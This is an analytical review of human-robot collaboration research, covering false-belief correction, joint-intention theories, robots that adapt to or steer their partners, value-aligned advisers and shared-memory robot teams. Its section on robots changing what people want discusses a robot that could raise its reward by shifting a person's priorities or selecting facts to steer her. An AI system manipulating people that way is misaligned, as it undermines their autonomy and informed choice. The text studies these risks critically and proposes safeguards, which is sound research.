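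The robot in *MindHelper* speaks or acts even less often. It watches a simulated home and does nothing about a false belief until that belief stops someone from getting on with a task. In one example, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot waits until he can't find the apple, then fetches it from the refrigerator and gives it to him.

To do this, a program called MindClaw keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the cases that needed help, and stayed out of 99.9% of those that didn't. General-purpose models connected directly to the simulator stepped in at the right time in at most 12% of cases. One of them never did anything, so it scored 100% for staying out and 0% for stepping in. MindClaw completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 4% for the best of the other models,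 GPT-5.4. When the researchers removed its record of beliefs, MindClaw completed none.

The program depends heavily on its record of beliefs, but it still misses most of the occasions when someone needs its help. Waiting until a false belief blocks someone's progress is also reasonable mainly when little is at stake, as when the person is looking for apples. If a searcher wrongly believes a floor is sound, the belief doesn't block her progress until she falls through. Under GOMA's rule, the robot would warn her earlier, provided it predicted that the warning would change her route.

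Even a relevant message can do harm if it arrives at a busy moment. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 20 people in a driving simulator that highlighted some cars and pedestrians. The simulator then paused, and participants had to say where the road users had been. In light traffic, highlighting a pedestrian on the far side of a junction made people much more likely to know about that pedestrian. In heavy traffic, highlighting the cars straight ahead made people less aware of those cars. Gao suggests that the drivers were already overloaded and that the cars were easy to see without help.

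### Correcting false beliefs in experiments

In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people a false belief. In an online simulation, each of 110 participants worked with one of four robots to tidy away a teddy bear and a ball. Participants saw where both toys were, then fog covered the room and the toys changed places. The robot asked which side it should start with.

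| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Her beliefs and desires | Went where she sent it, told her that someone had moved the toys, and asked which one to pick up |
| Her beliefs only | Told her that someone had swapped the toys, then picked up the one it had found |
| Her desires only | Went where she sent it and said it was picking up the object she had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the other side and said it was picking up the object |

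Participants found both robots that mentioned the swap easier to understand and predict overall than the two that didn't. They also said these robots better helped them understand what had changed (p ≤ 0.001 for each comparison). But the robot that considered both beliefs and desires did not score significantly higher than the one that considered only beliefs. The only significant difference in trust was between the beliefs-only robot and the one that ignored both.

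These ratings don't show that the robots corrected anyone's belief, because the researchers never asked participants afterwards where the toys were. They also don't show that a robot needs a model of the person. Two robots announced the swap and two didn't, so a robot that announced every change it noticed, without considering what anyone believed, might have done just as well. A better test would include such a robot and take place in a room where many irrelevant things change.

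One useful idea in the model behind the experiment is that telling someone a fact may not convince her. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked through two cases in which a person wants the ball and the robot tells her that the toys have moved. If she then sends the robot to the other side, the model infers that she knows where the ball is. If she still tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the model infers that she holds the false belief until she sees the robot holding the teddy bear. Her instructions may be a better check than asking her to repeat the fact, since people can repeat things they don't believe.

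An earlier experiment by Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange measured what people did instead of how they rated the robot. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, people making sushi noticed much sooner what they had missed when a robot took their beliefs into account and guided them to the right ingredient. But a hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the experiment shows that well-chosen corrections help, but not that a robot can choose them.

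In the kitchen experiment in Gao's dissertation, a robot decided when to speak to a person as they made apple juice together in a video game. The task took the person at least 62 actions. The robot estimated which plan she was following by comparing her movements with those it would expect under different plans. If she probably wasn't following the plan it had made for her, it explained what each of them should be doing and showed pictures of the result. If she continued anyway, it changed its plan to fit what she was doing.

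Ten people worked with this robot, which modelled their plans. Another ten had one that explained things whenever they had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and seven had one that never explained anything. On the first order of juice, people with the robot that modelled their plans finished sooner than those who got no explanations (p = 0.044). But the overall difference among the three groups was not significant (p = 0.152), and on the second order they took about the same time. Gao treats the first result as confirming the hypothesis, which seems too strong. However, he left out two people from the group without explanations because they got lost and never finished, and including them would probably have made the robot's explanations look more useful.

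The robot that modelled people's plans got higher ratings for helpfulness than the other two. People may have valued its timing, since the robot with the timer also gave explanations but got significantly lower ratings.

The robot in this kitchen never learns a fact from its partner. Gao treats the robot's model as the correct one, and only the robot sends messages. The robot changes its plan when its partner insists on doing something else, but it can't find out that she had a good reason. Gao leaves for future work a version in which both have information to share.

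A robot can also correct a person's false belief about it without words. In another of Gao's experiments, a person and a robot arm had to clear a table together, but the arm couldn't reach all of it. When the arm first made a few movements chosen to show where it could and couldn't reach, people estimated its reach more accurately and the pair worked better together.

### When correction makes things worse

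All these methods rely on a difference, either between two sets of beliefs or between what one partner does and what the other expected, so they can't catch an error that both share. If a person and a robot both think a weak floor is sound, the person will walk across it, as the robot expects, and neither will warn the other.

An exchange can also spread an error from one to the other. Suppose the robot mistakes a hot pipe in room B for a casualty and is certain about it. Under GOMA's rule, it tells her because this would change her plan. She believes it and heads for room B. They now agree, so neither has any reason to raise the subject again. It would help if each recorded where their beliefs came from. They could then see that everything they believe about room B depends on one sensor, and call out to the casualty before giving up on room A.

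A robot may also accept a mistaken correction, and the wheelchair robot is quite vulnerable to this. If its user says that the microwave is open, it changes its record to "open" regardless of what its sensors have reported. If she insists that there is a cup the camera can't find, it adds the cup to its record, but it also asks her to steer the gripper to the cup. This works as a check, because she can't steer it to a cup that isn't there. The researchers describe no such check for the microwave.

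The robot could instead treat what she says as evidence. Suppose its sensors make it 95% sure that the microwave is closed, and people are nine times as likely to call a door open when it is open as when it is closed. Her remark raises the probability that it is open from 5% to 32%, so the robot should look again before it moves a mug towards the door. If the robot had been only 70% sure, her remark would raise the probability from 30% to 79%, and the robot should probably believe her. To do this, the robot would need to estimate how reliable she is about microwaves and store probabilities instead of plain facts.

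They may also use the same word for different things. Say she radios that room A is clear, meaning that nobody is in it. The robot records that room A is clear, which in its program means free of obstacles. Their lists of facts now match. If the robot asks her to confirm that room A is clear, she will say yes, and neither will detect the misunderstanding.

The wheelchair robot had a milder form of this problem. Its database listed a kitchen cabinet under a product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. When the researchers gave the model a short dictionary of such names, its accuracy in explaining unmet conditions rose from 79% to 92%. The dictionary helps with words that look strange to a programmer, but it wouldn't help with "clear", because nobody would think of looking that up.

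Zhang, Sun and Guo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Conceptual Alignment in Human-Robot Dialogue*, argue that people and robots have to build up the meaning of concepts together, each influencing the other's understanding. They classify the conversations that do this by what triggers them and which levels of understanding they concern. They also provide a scheme for labelling speakers' moves, which could help researchers compare these conversations and design better ones.

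For room A, the two meanings lead to different actions. She expects the robot to skip the room, while the robot takes "clear" to mean that it can drive straight in and search. In their experiment, Moorman and colleagues propose to count the facts on which the person's and robot's lists differ, which would miss this mismatch. Their rule for stopping compares each one's plan with what the other expects, which would reveal it. The robot could find out sooner by asking her what it should do about room A than by asking her to repeat that the room is clear.

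## How can they settle on goals and plans, and who should give way?

The person and the robot can exchange evidence to settle whether the casualty is probably in room B, but that evidence doesn't determine how much danger is acceptable in getting there or which of them should go.

### A different kind of agreement for each component

The person and the robot should both believe what the evidence supports, whichever of them has it. The robot's sensor reading of the ceiling counts for more than the person's report, even though she is in charge of the search. It would still count for more if she had taken the reading and the robot had heard the report.

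Sensor data can't settle some disagreements about desires, such as when she would accept a small risk of injury to save ten minutes but the robot's weights favour waiting. She should normally have the final word, because it is her life and the robot is there to serve people's goals. The exceptions are mostly decisions that affect others, such as the casualty or the rescuers who would have to come in after her. But if she wants to start with room A only because of the report she heard, the robot can change that desire by telling her about its reading, without changing how she weighs speed against danger.

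The human's and robot's intentions need to be compatible, and neither partner has a general right to decide. If both are heading for room A, and turning back would take the human 40 seconds and the robot 10, the robot should go to room B instead. When neither knows how much giving way would delay the other, a simple default, such as the robot giving way at doors, may work better than a discussion.

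A human and a robot need to know what they disagree about before they can decide who should give way. An argument over a corridor may be about whether rubble blocks it, whether going through is worth the risk, or who gets to use it first.

### What a joint plan requires

Two agents can each intend to do their part and still lack a workable joint plan. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a convoy to show why. Driver A is leading driver B, who doesn't know the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises he doesn't know the way either, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if A does know the way, B may see him make an odd turn, conclude he has given up, and leave. If B stops with engine trouble, A may assume B now recognises the road.

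Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment. It begins when the two agents mutually believe that they haven't yet achieved a goal and that both want to. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. From then on, they also mutually believe that each is in one of three states:

- It still wants to achieve the goal.
- It believes they have achieved the goal, and wants this to be mutually believed.
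- It believes the goal is impossible, and wants this to be mutually believed.

The commitment ends only when they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. A robot that finds the casualty therefore has to tell the person, who would otherwise keep searching a dangerous building. She can assume that the robot is still searching until it tells her otherwise.

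Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers follow the same rules but don't act together. The theory assumes that partners can always get their messages through, which may not hold for radios in a collapsed building. Levesque and colleagues note that a commitment can have an expiry date. The searchers might agree that theirs lapses after 20 minutes, when both will return to the entrance.

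A joint commitment doesn't specify who does what. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's theory of SharedPlans, which Grosz and Sarit Kraus later revised, deals with this in more detail. It builds on an account of what a single agent needs to have a plan. The agent must believe that certain steps would achieve its goal and that it can carry them out. It must also intend to carry out each step, and to achieve the goal by doing so. To share a plan, partners need mutual beliefs about the steps and who will take them.

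Levesque and colleagues objected that Grosz and Sidner's version let a partner who privately found the goal impossible leave without telling the others. Grosz and Kraus revised it to add a commitment to the joint activity and to cover partners who know only some of the steps or who contract a step out to someone else. The searchers can therefore agree, before they know whether the casualty is trapped, that they will bring him out, and they can ask a second robot to clear the debris.

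Bratman's account of shared intention uses only ordinary intentions and beliefs. Each partner intends that they act together, partly because of the other's intention and through subplans that *mesh*, and all this is common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh if the partners could carry out both. The person can search upstairs while the robot searches the ground floor, but their subplans clash if she plans to leave by a staircase that the robot plans to fill with supports. Bratman adds that subplans might not mesh at first, and that intending them to mesh gives the partners a framework for bargaining. According to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, he later derived the meshing requirement from a broader one, that partners respond to each other's subplans and actions as they go. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, also lists a commitment to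 mutual support, so a robot that has finished its own floor should be ready to help with hers.

Bratman's conditions exclude what he calls the "mafia sense" of going to San Francisco together, in which one person travels in the trunk of the other's car. Similarly, a robot that blocks a corridor to force the person towards room B may get her there, but they aren't acting together.

The three theories place different demands on a robot.

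| Theory | What the robot has to represent | What it has to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Joint intentions | The goal, whether they have achieved it, and whether both know this | That they have achieved the goal or can't achieve it |
| SharedPlans | The steps, who will take each one, who is able to, and what is still undecided | Proposals for missing steps and for who should take them |
| Meshing subplans | Enough of her plan to check whether both plans can go ahead | Any clash, and a way round it |

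Philosophers disagree about whether acting together also creates obligations. Margaret Gilbert thinks it does. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she says that people share an intention only if they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". Bratman (2008) describes the resulting obligations as not essentially moral, though they entitle each partner to hold the other to its part. Designers may want robots to be bound in this way whether or not Gilbert is right about people. If a robot is holding up a beam while the person crawls underneath, it should stay until she agrees that it can leave, rather than just tell her that it is about to go.

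### A robot that finds out whether its partner will adapt

These theories don't determine whose plan a pair should follow when either would work but one is better. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies such a case, in which a person and the robot HERB carry a table out of a room. The better plan is for HERB to face the door, so that its sensor can see the way out. Someone who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the person and HERB push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

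The robot could always follow her, which may mean using the worse plan, or never follow her, which may cost it her trust. Instead, it estimates her adaptability $\alpha$, the probability that she will switch to its plan after a disagreement. It considers five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and treats them as equally likely at first. Leaving out some details, such as a small chance that she acts at random, it updates its estimate each time she insists on her own plan:

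$$b'(\alpha) \propto (1-\alpha)\, b(\alpha)$$

If she switches, it multiplies by $\alpha$ instead. At first it expects her to switch with probability 0.5. This falls to 0.25 after she insists once and to 0.17 after she insists twice.

The robot weighs the chance of a better result against the delay. A follow-up study gave the better plan a reward of 20 and the worse one 15, and reduced rewards by 10% for each step of delay. Giving way at once is then worth 15. If $q$ is the probability that she will switch, pushing for one more step before giving way is worth

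$$0.9\,\big(20q + 15(1-q)\big)$$

This is 15.75 when $q$ is 0.5 but only about 14.6 when $q$ is 0.25. In this simplified version, the robot pushes once and gives way if she insists.

The researchers tested the full model online with 69 people, all of whom initially preferred the worse plan. Participants clicked buttons to rotate the table and watched videos of the result. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a robot that never gave way, and a third did cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants ended up using the better plan, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone switched when the robot never gave way, because they couldn't finish otherwise, but they trusted that robot less than the adaptive one (p = 0.048). Participants rated the adaptive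 robot no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one.

The length of the robot's memory also mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot assumed that people reacted only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched back and forth between plans, like pedestrians trying to pass each other, and the robot mistook a person returning to her original plan for one who was adapting. The main experiment used a memory of three steps.

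The method may work less well with people who have worked with the robot before. In a second experiment, 43 people carried the table four times. Those who got their way in the first two trials trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched when it tried to guide them again. In a third experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where one of the two had to move aside. Of those who had insisted on their own plan with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. Some explained that they knew from the first task that the robot would eventually move. Others may have been stubborn, but even among those who had adapted in the first task, only half did so in the second.

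The robot also can't tell from its estimate of $\alpha$ why someone won't switch. She may not know about the sensor, she may think her way is quicker, or she may dislike walking backwards. The first two reasons concern beliefs and the third a desire, but the robot treats them all as a reluctance to adapt. If it told her that it couldn't see the door from her preferred side, it might not need to insist on its own way.

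### Telling her what to do, or why

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let the robot speak in the same task, but it never mentioned the sensor. They compared three versions with 151 people. Without speech, 60% of participants adopted the better plan. When the robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", every participant did, and their trust in it was equivalent to the other group's trust in the silent robot.

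A third version could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". With this robot, 79% of participants adopted the better plan, which was not significantly more than with the silent one. The researchers also could not show that trust was equivalent. When the robot dropped "I think", the figure was 90%, but this difference wasn't significant either. Several participants doubted that the robot knew best, and one commented, "he thinks that he knows better than me."

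The researchers conclude that robots should be judicious about explaining *why*. This seems too broad, because the robot only claimed to know better and gave no reason that anyone could assess. They mention a driving study by Koo and colleagues in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved performance, and they note that a driver can check such a message, while their own participants couldn't check the robot's. A fairer test of explanations would have the robot say what it can't see.

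### When the robot doesn't need her cooperation

With the table, even a robot rewarded only for finishing has to take the person's resistance into account. But when she steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm moves anything. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that an arm maximising task performance alone would ignore her input. They therefore penalised the arm for every step on which it seemed to pursue a different goal from hers. This penalty is the only reason the arm gives way, and its size determines how easily the arm does so.

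In a test of this, 51 people had to clear two bottles off a table with a robot arm. In the last trial, nine of the 16 people with the adaptive arm went for the bottle it favoured instead of their original choice. When the arm followed people's preferences, 15 of 17 stuck to their choice in every trial. Trust did not differ significantly between these two groups, but people trusted the adaptive arm more than one that ignored them (p = 0.010).

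But the bottle that the arm favoured was better only according to the arm's reward function. The researchers asked each participant which bottle she wanted first and then made the other one the arm's optimal goal, to imitate a task in which the robot has information she lacks. More than half the participants therefore gave up their choice for no real benefit. The experiment shows that a robot can guide people without losing much trust, but this is desirable only if the robot's plan really is better.

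Some later work relies less on that assumption. The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) includes a 36-participant study by Zhou Hua and colleagues (2021) in which a person and a robot, both with incomplete information, negotiated through touch. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), the robot chooses between showing a person what it can do and taking the best action given what the person already knows. Teams performed better with this robot than with robots that assumed the person would adapt completely.

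In her Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, Zhao (2026) argues that robots should support people throughout alignment. Current methods require a person to supervise constantly and to understand exactly where the robot is misaligned. Zhao's robots ask for help when unsure, adjust their uncertainty estimates using occasional human feedback, and negotiate when to hand over control. She finds that a robot's uncertainty only partially matches people's judgments about when someone needs to intervene. A robot that gave way only when it was unsure would therefore sometimes keep control when its partner thought a person should take over.

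Most of this research assumes that the person and the robot ultimately want the same thing. The IEEE RO-MAN workshop *M.I.L.E* (2026) was about coordination when the person's and the robot's goals may conflict.

### When the robot changes what she wants

A robot can also end a disagreement about desires by changing what the person wants. Suppose the robot searches slowly but safely, scoring 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for safety. The person gives speed a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, so the search is worth 0.55 to her. If the robot persuaded her to swap the weights, the same search would be worth 0.75. A robot rewarded for satisfying her values could therefore gain 0.20 by changing them instead of improving the search.

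Designers could remove this incentive by scoring the robot with the weights she had at the start. But people also change their priorities for good reasons. If she has a narrow escape and decides that saving a few minutes isn't worth the danger, a robot scored by her old weights would keep rushing her. Scoring it by her new weights respects her change of mind, but also rewards the robot for causing such changes. To choose between them, designers would have to consider how the change came about.

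Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that robots should influence people intentionally. Their paper, presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS, is a research proposal with a small pilot study. The robot keeps track of the task $e$ and estimates the person's internal state $p$, which includes her trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. Its reward for an action $a$ has two parts:

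$$R(e,p,a) = \langle r_{\text{task}}(e,a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a) \rangle$$

The first part rewards progress on the task and the second rewards her satisfaction. If her trust is falling, the robot might slow down and make its movements clearer to repair the relationship.

Rewarding a robot for satisfying people is risky because it could raise their satisfaction by lowering their expectations. Tsoi and colleagues draw on prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they expected. They suggest that a robot might sometimes try to exceed low expectations and so pleasantly surprise people. But if satisfaction were simply performance minus expectation, lowering a searcher's expectation by 2 points would please her as much as performing 2 points better. A searcher who underestimates the robot might then take on dangerous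 work that it could have done for her.

Tsoi and colleagues call this kind of danger "influential inseparability", meaning that a robot able to influence someone's mental state for the better can use the same mechanism for the worse. They argue that robots affect people whether or not designers model the effect, and that designers can limit this effect only if they model it. They suggest limiting how quickly a robot may change someone's trust and adding reward terms that protect the person's autonomy, but leave the details to future work.

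They are right that a robot can't respect a limit on something it doesn't represent. But modelling her trust doesn't require rewarding the robot for her satisfaction. It could use the model just to notice when she trusts it too much or too little. A limit on how fast trust changes could also backfire. If the robot's camera fails, her trust in its reports should drop immediately, but the limit might discourage the robot from telling her. A better target would be the gap between how much she trusts the robot and how reliable it is.

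In the pilot study, students drove a Boston Dynamics Spot robot around obstacles, following instructions to drive either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The observers evidently noticed when the robot drove badly and changed their beliefs accurately, but the study doesn't show that robots can change people's values.

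*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) notes that people may trust robots more when the robots seem to share their values, and warns that someone could use trusted robots to manipulate people. In the repeated table task, people who trusted the robot more and themselves less were more likely to adopt its plan. A robot that has aligned with someone's values may therefore be better able to change those values.

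### Consent, disclosure and unequal rules

One safeguard is to get the person's consent before a search. She could agree that the robot may argue with her about routes but may not try to change how much danger she accepts. Asking beforehand is better than afterwards, because someone whose priorities have changed will probably approve of the change. But she can't consent to kinds of influence that nobody has foreseen, and a robot that asked permission every time would be a nuisance. In the bottle experiment, the researchers warned participants that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Participants could therefore expect disagreement, but they weren't told that the robot would try to guide them towards a different choice.

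Robots may lose less influence through disclosure than designers fear. The robot that openly told people which way to turn the table persuaded all of them and kept their trust. But disclosure may not protect people much, since many might have followed a bad instruction too. A fuller disclosure would also tell people that the robot will give way if they insist. The hallway experiment suggests that people who know this are more likely to insist, so a robot that fully explained its strategy might guide fewer people to the better plan.

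A third option is to give the person and the robot different rights to change each other. Applied to each component, the rules might look like this:

| Component | How the robot may change the person | How the person may change the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | By giving her evidence, including evidence against its own view | By giving it evidence, which it weighs by how reliable she is |
| Desire | By asking what she wants and pointing out consequences, with no reward for changing her priorities | By setting its weights, within limits that protect other people |
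| Intention | By proposing a plan and giving reasons, without forcing her to follow it | By proposing a plan, or by refusing one that involves her |

The same rules apply to the human and the robot for beliefs, but the rules for desires are deliberately unequal. For intentions, the robot can decline its own part in a plan but can't make the human carry out hers. If she insists on crossing a floor that the robot knows is weak, it should warn her and may refuse to follow, but it shouldn't lock the door to stop her.

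These rules are hardest to enforce where beliefs shape desires. A robot that favours room B could steer her there by mentioning only the true facts that support its choice. If the robot uses an explicit planner, engineers could check for this by rerunning the same situation with the robot set to favour room A. If it then tells her different facts, it is selecting them to support its preference.

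## Does aligning mental models make human-robot teams work better?

Explaining plans, correcting beliefs and negotiating over goals take time and attention, so they are worth doing only if they help the team. Psychologists first looked for this benefit in human teams.

### Evidence from human teams

In an influential 2000 study, John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator. Pairs with more similar mental models of the task and of their teamwork went on to coordinate and perform better. The analysis suggested that similar models improved performance by improving coordination, as the theory predicts.

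In 2010, Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. Teams that scored higher on team cognition tended to perform better, even after controlling for coordination and motivation.

These are correlations, so something else, such as talent, may explain them. Two talented pilots will both learn how the simulator works, so their mental models will be similar because both are accurate, and they will also fly well. Measuring the models before the mission rules out the possibility that success made them more similar, but talent could still explain both the similarity and the success.

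To find out whether sharing a model improves performance, researchers would have to choose at random which teams share one. This is hard with people, because any training that makes their models more similar probably teaches them other things too. It is much easier with robots, because an engineer can connect two of them to the same memory.

### Two robots with one memory

In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues ran such an experiment in virtual reality. The participant played an astronaut orbiting Mars. Her main task was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover announced their coordinates, one every minute. Meanwhile, tubes in her spacecraft's three wings kept breaking, and she had to switch off each damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it.

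The robots worked on their own unless the participant gave them a spoken order. Each robot looked for damage in one wing, went to the damaged tubes in order of urgency, and then moved to the next wing that it believed had no other robot in it. In half the teams, the robots shared a single store of beliefs, so each always knew where the other was and what it had repaired. In the other half, each robot had its own store and couldn't communicate with the other. Participants could pass news between them but generally didn't.

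| | Separate memories | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Length of game | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Accuracy of the map | 63% | 81% |
| Score (length × accuracy) | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |

The game ended sooner if the team neglected the tubes, so a longer game was better. All the differences were significant except the one in repair time. Robots with separate memories were more likely to end up in the same wing, or to spend about 30 seconds travelling to a wing that the other robot had just finished. Robots with a shared memory needed less supervision, which left the participant more time for the map. But participants in both groups rated their workload about the same. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to put any effort they saved into the main task.

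Both groups of robots followed the same rules, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations from human teams. But the robots shared their model with each other, not with the person. Gervits and colleagues suggest that robots with a shared memory also gave her better answers, which may have helped her plan. However, people rarely asked the robots about the state of the task and didn't rate their own situation awareness any higher. The experiment shows that a robot benefits from accurate beliefs about its teammate when it gets them without effort. A person can't read a robot's memory directly, so she has to take time to listen or watch.

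The study was also small. The researchers analysed 26 people, after excluding two who had technical problems and eight whose games were very short or whose maps were entirely wrong. Excluding those eight could have made the difference between the groups look larger or smaller, depending on which group they came from. The researchers also told only one group that its robots shared information, which may have led those participants to supervise the robots less.

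### A robot that adopts the person's values

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list trust, better coordination and fewer misunderstandings among the benefits of a shared mental model. But trust and performance don't always improve together.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) had students search 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robot adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, but participants who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. The adviser had its own weights for health and time, and the participant made the final decision.

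The adviser could estimate the participant's weights from whether she took its advice. It assumed that she would do so with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q$$

where $t$ is her trust in it, from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the probability that she would have chosen the recommended action anyway. Only $q$ depends on her values, so the adviser learns little from agreement when she trusts it. Suppose it recommends the armoured robot. Someone who mostly cares about time would have chosen that with probability 0.2, and someone who mostly cares about health with probability 0.8. If $t$ is 0.9, they accept with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.98, which are hard to tell apart. A refusal is much more informative, because the first person is four times as likely to refuse as the second, however much they trust the adviser.

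Each participant worked with three versions of the adviser. The first assumed she had the same weights as it did. The second learned her weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third adopted her weights.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, with 30 people, the adviser started with an estimate of people's weights based on earlier data. The second time, with 24 people, it started by treating all possible weights as equally likely.

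| | Assumed her weights | Learned but didn't adopt them | Adopted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice taken, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice taken, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

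A robot adviser that adopted the participant's values earned more trust only when it started without a good estimate of them. In that experiment, adopting the values also reduced the participant's workload and frustration. When the advisers started with a good estimate, participants were less willing to rely on the one that adapted than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adapting adviser's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable.

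A good guess about what people generally want may therefore matter more than learning each person's preferences. The adviser that didn't learn, in the first experiment, earned more trust than the adaptive one in the second, although different people took part. All the participants in both experiments were students at one university, and most cared more about health than time, so a single guess would probably work less well for a more varied group.

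Team performance didn't change significantly in either experiment. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which also reports the second experiment, suggests that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. If so, they would have made much the same choices whatever the adviser recommended, and the adaptive version would just have agreed with them more often. The experiments were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the second, average scores differed by at most about 6 points, while individual scores had standard deviations of 14 to 19. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, which reports an earlier experiment with 12 people, mentions better performance in its conclusion, but its results cover only trust and agreement.

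In the Scout game, better alignment on values didn't raise trust, perhaps because the game was too safe. A simulation by Bhat and colleagues fits this explanation. Mismatched weights reduced trust in the robot only a little when 30% of sites contained a threat, but much more when 70% did. However, the researchers wrote the rule for how the simulated people gained and lost trust, so the result still needs testing on real people.

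The simulation also includes a case in which matching values didn't produce trust. If the person and the adviser are both extremely cautious, and a site has a 30% chance of containing a gunman, both would choose to send in the armoured robot. But 70% of the time the site is empty, and the simulated person then counts the advice as bad because it wasted time. She loses trust in the adviser because she judges its advice by what happened instead of by what could have been known beforehand. Adjusting the adviser's weights wouldn't fix this, but reminding her of the odds might.

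### An agent that models its partner

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether theory of mind helps a team. They analysed data from 68 people who each cooked burgers with an AI agent in a version of Overcooked. The kitchen had narrow aisles, so the two cooks could get in each other's way. The three kinds of burger shared ingredients, so neither cook could tell from a single action which burger the other was making.

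Handwritten rules controlled most of the agent's moment-to-moment behaviour, and the language model GPT-4o mini adjusted the agent's plans. In the version with theory of mind, the model also wrote a short description of the person every 75 steps of the 500-step game. For example, it might write that the person dealt with urgent orders first and liked to prepare the bread, then suggest how the agent should adapt. Participants played three games with each version, without knowing which was which.

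The researchers also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages. The table gives the average of each person's best score with each version.

| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Giving the agent theory of mind made no significant difference to the scores, and its share of the work rose by only about two percentage points. People felt that the agent with theory of mind understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also said they understood it better, but that effect was about half as large.

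Zhang and colleagues write that theory of mind made people in every group feel better understood, but the figures in their appendix don't fully support this. People who could send messages to a silent agent rated this feeling 3.59 out of 5 when the agent had theory of mind and 4.00 when it didn't. The two figures may have been switched by mistake, since swapping them would bring the appendix roughly into line with the reported effect. Zhang and colleagues also credit theory of mind with reducing failures such as missed orders and kitchen fires, but the only figure they give for failures compares the message groups, not agents with and without theory of mind.

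Communication had a clearer effect. Teams that couldn't send messages scored highest. Teams that could send them both ways scored lowest and averaged 0.77 more failures than teams in which only the person could send messages.

This result partly reflects the interface. To send a message, participants had to click one of 11 ready-made buttons while using the keyboard to cook. Most of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and they said that messages increased their workload and hurt their performance. Most people who received messages from the agent found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what it did instead. Some noticed that its actions didn't match its messages. But those who did read the messages said they could skip tasks the agent had already claimed, so the content was sometimes useful. Speaking aloud might have taken less effort.

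The experiment was also not a very demanding test of theory of mind. Both cooks could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was holding, so a false belief about it was unlikely to last. The agent's descriptions of the person mostly covered habits. The agent without these descriptions could still look through the history of the game and was instructed to consider how to coordinate with the person.

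It is also unclear how much the descriptions improved the agent's play. Zhang and colleagues paired both versions of the agent with a fixed computer program. The version with theory of mind averaged 136 points over ten games, and the other averaged 115.5. They call this result conclusive, but the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 26 and 30. A t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

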